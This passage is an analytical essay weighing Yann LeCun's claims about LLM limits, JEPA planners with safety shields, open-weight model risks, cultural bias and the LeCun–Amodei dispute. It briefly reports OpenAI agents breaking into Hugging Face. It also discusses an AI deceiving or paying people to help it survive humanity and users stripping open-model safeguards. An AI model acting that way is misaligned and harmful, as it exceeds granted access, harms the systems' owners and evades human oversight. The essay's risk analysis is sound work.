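LeCun's 2023 slides listed "reasoning, planning, math" and the use of tools such as search engines and calculators as things LLMs are not good for. Later results count against the entry for math. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written, computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five outside experts accepted the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that on 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that had been an open conjecture since the late 1970s.

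LeCun made his exception for mathematics and software, which Park reported from Seoul, two weeks before the Yang–Mills proof. At VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, he said LLMs were superhuman at translation and some coding but were a way to spread knowledge rather than generate it, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. The proof is new knowledge because no human had found it, so his description no longer fits mathematics.

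The reason for the exception is that a proof checker can reject a faulty step, and a test suite can reject a faulty program, after which the model tries again. Errors are then no longer permanent, so LeCun's formula stops applying. But this can't be the whole explanation, because LLMs have also improved a great deal at tasks that have no automatic checker. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced a test that gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026.

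The evidence best supports LeCun's criticism on tasks where models have to see or move. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, based on ones that some model had got wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, so some weakness remains but it is no longer large on questions of this kind. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) found a larger weakness when it tested two models from 2025 on embodied tasks, which require acting in a physical setting. As the tasks grew longer, success fell from 93% to 7% for GPT-5-mini and from 96% to 4% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Newer models may do better, but LeCun predicted this kind of decline.

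### Whether danger requires a human-like world model

LeCun treats the lack of a world model as a reason not to fear present AI. The strength of that reason depends on the harm. A system that breaks into a company's computers needs to predict how software and the people who run it will respond, but it doesn't need to know how a glass falls off a table. People have written down much of what it does need to know. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so without the physical understanding that LeCun says LLMs lack.

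Killing everyone would be harder. Somebody would have to make and spread a weapon, and an AI that outlasted humanity would need power stations and chip factories to keep running. An AI that cannot operate robots would depend on people for this work. This dependence is a real obstacle to extinction through loss of control, and it supports LeCun's view of the systems of 2026. It is a weaker obstacle to misuse, because a human attacker could do the physical work. A system could also pay or deceive people into helping it.

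The obstacle is also temporary if LeCun's research succeeds, because JEPA is meant to give machines the physical understanding they now lack. His case would then have to rest on the guardrails, so it matters how well JEPA planners work and whether anyone can make them obey constraints.

### How well JEPA planners work

*V-JEPA 2* reports one of the first substantial tests of a world model on real robots. Meta's researchers first trained a network on internet video to predict abstract representations of hidden parts of a scene. They then froze that network and trained a second one on under 62 hours of robot-arm video to predict how each action would change the representation. A person gives the system a picture of the goal. The planner samples many action sequences, keeps those whose predicted end state is closest to the goal, and samples again around them. After several rounds, the robot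 carries out the first action and the planner repeats the process.

The system controlled robot arms in two laboratories that were not in its training data, and in three reaching tasks it moved the gripper to within 4 cm of the goal. It needed about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with roughly four minutes for a planner that generates pixels, according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026). These results support LeCun's claims that abstract prediction is efficient and that a robot can learn from little robot data. But for picking up an object and putting it down elsewhere, the researchers supplied pictures of two intermediate steps as well as the goal, so people did the high-level planning. The planner also minimised only the distance to the goal, without the guardrails in LeCun's planning rule.

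Later work has found planning difficult even in toy worlds. *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models* (Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, January 2026), which LeCun co-authored, calls the ability of JEPAs to support planning "limited". One difficulty is that the network can represent two states as similar even when they are many steps apart, as when a goal lies just behind a wall. The paper's remedy is to train the network so that the distance between two representations reflects the number of steps between the states. In mazes on a four-by-four grid, this raised the success rate from 54% for a standard JEPA to 63%. In a room divided by a wall with one door, where the agent took short steps, the rate rose from 55% to 71%.

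*Infrastructure-Centric World Models* (Meng and Ai, 2026) reports that LeWorldModel, which LeCun and colleagues published in March 2026, trains stably from raw pixels and plans 48 times faster than systems built on large pretrained models. In October, *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) described a JEPA trained to propose likely actions as well as predict their results, so that its planner starts from those actions instead of random ones. Across ten simulated tasks, it succeeded 93.5% of the time, compared with 50.9% for LeWorldModel. When the researchers moved the goal 100 steps away in four of the tasks, LeWAM succeeded 46.2% of the time and LeWorldModel 10.9%.

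That last result points to a difficulty that LeCun's alternative shares with LLMs. A JEPA planner looks ahead by feeding its own predictions back into the world model, so its errors can compound too. *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) tested LeWorldModel in simulated driving with goals at increasing distances. The model reached 97% to 100% of goals about a metre away, 30% to 33% at 2.4 metres and at most 21% at 4 metres. The tests at each distance used different drives, so distance may not be the only cause of the decline, but Kim and colleagues consider accumulating error a likely cause.

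AMI Labs has added little to this public evidence. In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, its vice-president of world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). Kim and colleagues, at two American universities and Toyota, ran the experiments that bear most directly on LeCun's safety claims.

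They set out to make a JEPA planner park a car or a tractor-trailer without hitting anything or, in the trailer's case, jackknifing. Their method has three parts:

1. One added network converts the world model's abstract predictions into a path for the vehicle, and another marks the unsafe areas in the current image.
2. The researchers compared predicted with actual paths on 1,000 recorded drives that they had kept out of training. From the errors they worked out how far to widen each predicted path so that it should contain the true one 95% of the time.
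3. The planner accepts a manoeuvre only if the whole widened path is safe and the vehicle can still stop safely afterwards. Otherwise it falls back on an earlier plan that passed.

The tractor-trailer was the hardest test, with 96 trials for each planner:

| Planner | Successful | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel with a penalty for predicted danger | 35.4% | 41.7% |
| JEPA-Shield with the safety check switched off | 60.4% | 34.4% |
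| Full JEPA-Shield | 82.3% | 0% |

These results are encouraging for LeCun. The safety check made the planner more successful as well as safer, contrary to the common assumption that safety must reduce performance. JEPA-Shield also performed far better in new situations than a robot-control model from NVIDIA that learned by imitating demonstrations. The NVIDIA model parked the car in every trial that replayed its training examples but in only 15.6% of new trials.

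The first row of the table fits LeCun's case less well. A penalty for predicted danger is close to his weighted guardrail cost, and the vehicle still ended in an unsafe state in two out of five trials. The planners in the first and last rows also differ in other ways, so comparing them does not cleanly test penalties against hard constraints. Still, the result is what one would expect if a planner's other goals can outweigh a penalty, or if the planner can be wrong about when the penalty applies.

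Finding no unsafe outcomes in 96 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The mathematical guarantee is for 95%, and it holds only if new situations resemble those used to measure the errors. It covers mistakes about the vehicle's motion but not about where the obstacles are. The researchers could also define exactly what counts as a collision or a jackknife, but nobody has a comparable definition of harm to people for a general-purpose machine. Byrnes found this gap in LeCun's design.

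## What the record of open models shows about safety, democracy and culture

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove its guardrails. LeCun still expects openness to make AI safer, because outsiders can find flaws that the developer missed, well-meaning users can stay ahead of malicious ones, and no single company controls the technology.

### The comparison with open-source software

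As LeCun told the Senate in 2023, the internet runs on open-source programs such as Linux, an operating system whose code anyone can read. A programmer who spots a faulty line can propose a correction. The maintainers check it, and an update replaces the faulty line on millions of machines.

Only part of that process carries over to open-weight models. Outsiders can test a model and publish what they find, but they can't point to a faulty line of code, because the model's behaviour depends on billions of weights at once. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and concluded that open release makes people more likely to discover flaws, though it doesn't guarantee that they will. But a developer can't recall released weights, reliably monitor their use or make anyone install a corrected version.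 Malicious users can also remove an open model's safeguards much more easily than a closed model's.

Engineers have made some progress on this. Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that filtering harmful material out of the training data can protect against later tampering ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though the model may also lose useful abilities. When OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, it reported that even versions altered to be harmful stayed below its threshold for high capability. Filtering out knowledge that helps with cyberattacks is harder, because attackers and defenders need the same skill at finding software flaws.

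### The evidence on biological weapons

In 2023 and 2024 LeCun could point to the absence of mass harm from released models. For bioweapons he also had the RAND study. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, asked 12 teams of three researchers to play attackers in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two had the internet plus one of two LLMs from summer 2023. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per member. Eight experts then scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility (B) and operational feasibility (O), and the researchers combined the scores:

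viability = √(B × O)

This formula penalises a plan that is strong in one respect but very weak in the other. One team scored 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology, so its viability score was only 2.37.

Plans made with an LLM averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for plans made without one. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64), and no plan reached the satisfactory range.

LeCun's summary, that the models did not help at all, is stronger than these results support. With so few teams, the figures are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. The study also tested only planning, not laboratory work. LeCun said the models did not help because they were not very smart, but one of them was unhelpful partly because it refused to answer many detailed questions. Users can remove that kind of safeguard from an open model. However, the other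 model answered more freely, and its teams averaged only 2.96, against 3.64 for the teams with the first model, which fits LeCun's explanation better.

Later evidence is less reassuring. RAND itself has republished a Nature article by Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024), *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*. Bengio and colleagues describe one study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. In another, models without the relevant safeguards gave substantial help with tasks that stand in for acquiring a bioweapon. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices. An attacker still has to obtain equipment and materials and carry out difficult procedures, so how much the real danger has grown remains very uncertain.

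Those precautions matter for open release because, as Bengio and colleagues estimate, the best open models trail the best closed ones by less than a year. So by mid-2026, open models were probably about as capable in general as the closed models that companies chose to protect in 2025. Their abilities in biology may differ, especially if a developer has filtered the training data, but nobody can monitor the downloaded copies.

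LeCun also argued that anything an LLM could supply was already on Google. This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. Looking at marginal risk is a sensible way to judge a single model, but small additions can build up over a series of releases. If each of ten releases raises the chance of some harm by a tenth, the chance ends up about 2.6 times as high.

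### Whether defenders stay ahead

LeCun's hope that "my good AI" will beat "your bad AI" depends on how quickly and cheaply defenders can respond, which varies by field. A software company can send every customer a fix at almost no cost. In biology, Mouton and colleagues cite estimates that a university laboratory could recreate a dangerous virus for as little as $100,000, while a complex vaccine against it could cost over $1 billion. Better AI might help design the vaccine faster, but people would still have to manufacture it and give it to millions.

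Cyberattacks are now the best test of the claim, because attackers already use AI for them. Developers increasingly report that attackers, some linked to states, are using their models, according to Bengio and colleagues. So far, AI has mainly sped up or scaled up existing kinds of attack, and its effect on how often attacks happen is still unknown.

LeCun can no longer claim that there has been no misuse, but he can say that defenders mostly face kinds of attack they already know. One attacker also relied heavily on Claude, Anthropic's closed model, to write malware, which helps his case because it shows that criminals can use a model even when its weights are private. Still, a company that runs a closed model can cut off a criminal's account when it finds one, which isn't possible when an attacker runs an open model on their own computer.

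Defenders use open models too. In 2025 the networking company Cisco built Foundation-Sec-8B, a model for security analysts, on top of Meta's Llama. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, an analysis by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists authorised security testing and work with sensitive data among the professional uses for which open models remain important. A hospital, for instance, can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company. These benefits do not show, however, that open models help defenders more than attackers. One of the clearer cases of AI stopping a real attack involves a closed system. Big Sleep, Google's agent for finding software flaws, reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025.

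Open release gives attackers and defenders the same model on the same day. A company with a closed model can give defenders a head start by offering it first to organisations it has vetted, as some developers now do in cybersecurity and biology. But the company then decides who counts as a defender, and LeCun doesn't want any company to have that sort of power.

### How much power an assistant gives its owner

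LeCun repeated his political argument in June 2026 at a United Nations conference on open-source technology. He warned that a few companies on the US West Coast and in China could come to mediate everyone's dealings with information, which would endanger cultural diversity, democracy and human rights (Vaughan-Nichols, *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward*, 2026). The forecast that assistants will be everywhere looks sound so far, as Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems by early 2026.

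It is less clear how far an assistant's owner could control what those users believe. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as human-written content in experiments. That makes LeCun's fear plausible, but persuading people with a text in an experiment differs from steering an assistant's users for years.

LeCun worries about omission as well as persuasion. An assistant that supplies nearly everything people read could influence them over many years by leaving subjects out. Even a small shift in opinion across all voters could decide a close election. Users who noticed could switch to another assistant if one were available.

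### Whether many assistants would be different

Studies support LeCun's premise that models have cultural leanings. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models*, compared five OpenAI models' answers to questions about values with survey data from many countries. All five answered like people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the researchers told the three newer models to answer as a person from a particular country would, the answers moved closer to local opinion for 71% to 81% of countries. This counts against LeCun's claim that only an open platform can serve every culture, because a single instruction partly corrected the closed models.

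Having many models to choose from does not guarantee diverse views, either. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues gave open and closed models questions that have many good answers, and different companies' models gave strikingly similar ones. Asked for a metaphor about time, most described it as a river or a weaver. LeCun's shared base model could limit diversity in the same way as a single agency supplying every newspaper's articles, unless the assistants built on it can differ greatly from it.

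Openness lets people correct a bias they dislike. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its open-weight R1 model to avoid subjects that the Chinese government censors. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a retrained version, R1 1776, that would discuss them. Perplexity could not have retrained a closed model without its owner's help. Examples of this kind are the strongest support for LeCun's case, but the same freedom lets other people remove safeguards.

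Some countries have gone further and trained their own models. In September 2025, Swiss public institutions released Apertus, a model trained on text in more than 1,000 languages, with open training data and code as well as weights. In India, which has over 20 official languages, *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (Pundalik, Patel and colleagues, 2025) presented a small model as an answer to the dominance of English in training data. The group behind it, BharatGen, has secured close to ₹1,000 crore (a little over $100 million) and 13,640 advanced chips, according to Analytics India Magazine, and hopes to build a trillion-parameter model. Few countries could spend as much, and developers of leading models spend several times more on each model.

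### Project Tapestry

LeCun proposes that countries deal with the cost by training a model together. In April 2026 the AI Alliance launched Project Tapestry to try this, with LeCun as its chief science adviser. In the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, he concedes that open weights alone do not let people take part in training a model, because most of the world only downloads the result. This standard of openness is more demanding than the one Llama met, since Meta trained Llama by itself and then released it.

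Tapestry's partners keep their sensitive data and exchange parameter vectors, which are lists of a model's weights. In the basic version of this method, called federated learning, every partner starts with the same vector w and trains it on local data. Partner i then sends back a changed vector wᵢ, and a coordinator averages the results:

w(new) = Σᵢ (nᵢ / N) wᵢ

Here nᵢ is the amount of data that partner i used and N is the total. Suppose that after training, one weight is 0.30 in India and 0.50 in Australia, and India used three times as much data as Australia. The merged weight is 0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.35. The coordinator sends the merged vector to both partners, and they train again.

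On 1 September 2026 the project reported its first result. Four sites in India, Australia and the United States had trained and tuned shared models without moving any training data. The trials also showed how much work remains:

- With the total amount of training held constant, halving the number of merges made the result about a third worse.
- The Indian site had faster equipment than the Australian one, finished its data first and merged only a couple of updates from its partner.
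- Further training on culturally grounded text changed a model's answers to surveys about values, but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use.

The last result matters for LeCun's political argument because, if it holds for larger models, a country could adapt a shared base model, see its own values in the survey answers and still have an assistant that behaves much like everybody else's. It is also a reason to be cautious about Tao and colleagues' finding, which rested on survey answers. The project plans to study this problem next. Training a base model on more varied data from the start might work better than adjusting one afterwards.

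The uneven equipment creates a political problem as well as a technical one, since partners with more computing power may shape the model more. Keeping data at home does not fully protect it either. AI Alliance's *The week AI sovereignty became an engineering discipline* acknowledges that a model can memorise private data, which would then be passed on with the weights.

LeCun told the UN conference that this kind of collaboration could surpass proprietary systems. So far, institutions in different countries have shown that they can train models together. The project plans to train its first small model from scratch by the end of 2026. It does not expect to attempt a frontier model before summer 2027, and doing so will depend on finding the computing power, data and money.

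### Who pays for open models

Until a consortium can afford a frontier model, open platforms depend on organisations that choose to give their models away. Meta was the most important of these while LeCun worked there, though its licences always restricted what people could do with Llama. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open source. Meta still supports open models in principle, and signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter asking US policymakers not to restrict them prematurely. But Google and OpenAI also signed the letter while keeping their best models closed.

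Chinese developers now dominate open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), and the letter followed the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. In 2023 LeCun told the Senate that open release would help the United States stay ahead and ensure that base models reflected American values. Three years later, developers who want a strong open model often have to start from a Chinese one. But when DeepSeek released a leading model in 2025, LeCun said that open models were catching up with closed ones, rather than China catching up with the United States, according to 观察者网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026).

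LeCun is right that openness makes a supplier's nationality matter less, as the retrained version of R1 illustrates. A supplier also cannot take back a model it has released, which worries safety researchers but protects users in this case. But an old model soon falls behind, and nobody can make Chinese companies publish the next one. Free models from a few companies therefore only partly achieve LeCun's goal of avoiding dependence on a few companies.

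### The dispute with Anthropic

On 22 November 2026 LeCun accused Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of exaggerating the dangers of AI since 2019 to get open models banned and keep control of the technology. *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026) reports that LeCun compared this to the Ottoman Empire's ban on printing in Arabic. LeCun was responding to a video of Amodei's July 2023 Senate testimony, in which Amodei said that a developer loses all control over a model after an uncontrolled release.

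LeCun says the exaggeration began with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first withheld as too dangerous while Amodei was a research executive there. That alarm does look excessive now. 观察者网 reports that Cornell researchers tested how credible people found the model's writing. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 of a version half its size that OpenAI had already released. One false alarm is a reason to ask for evidence the next time, but we can infer little from it about models that can break into computer networks.

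In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* (July 2026), Amodei denies that the company has ever advocated banning such models. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He asks instead for controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale copying of closed models through their outputs, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also rejects the industry letter's claims that open weights necessarily help people develop safeguards and that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, particularly in biology, and wants tests before release to settle the matter.

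These measures do not amount to a ban on all open models, so LeCun's charge misstates Anthropic's declared policy. It is still fair to ask whether they would leave many powerful models open. The first two would slow the Chinese laboratories that now supply most of the powerful open models. The third applies the same rule to every model, but open models would find it harder to meet. A company can monitor and filter the use of a closed model that has dangerous abilities, while anyone testing an open model has to assume that somebody will remove its safeguards. Above some level of ability, perhaps only closed models would pass.

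Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's worries about cybersecurity credible, but warns that restrictions may favour large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers. It recommends regulating models by capability and risk instead of by openness alone. That is close to what Amodei proposes and compatible with LeCun's concession to the Senate that not every model should be open.
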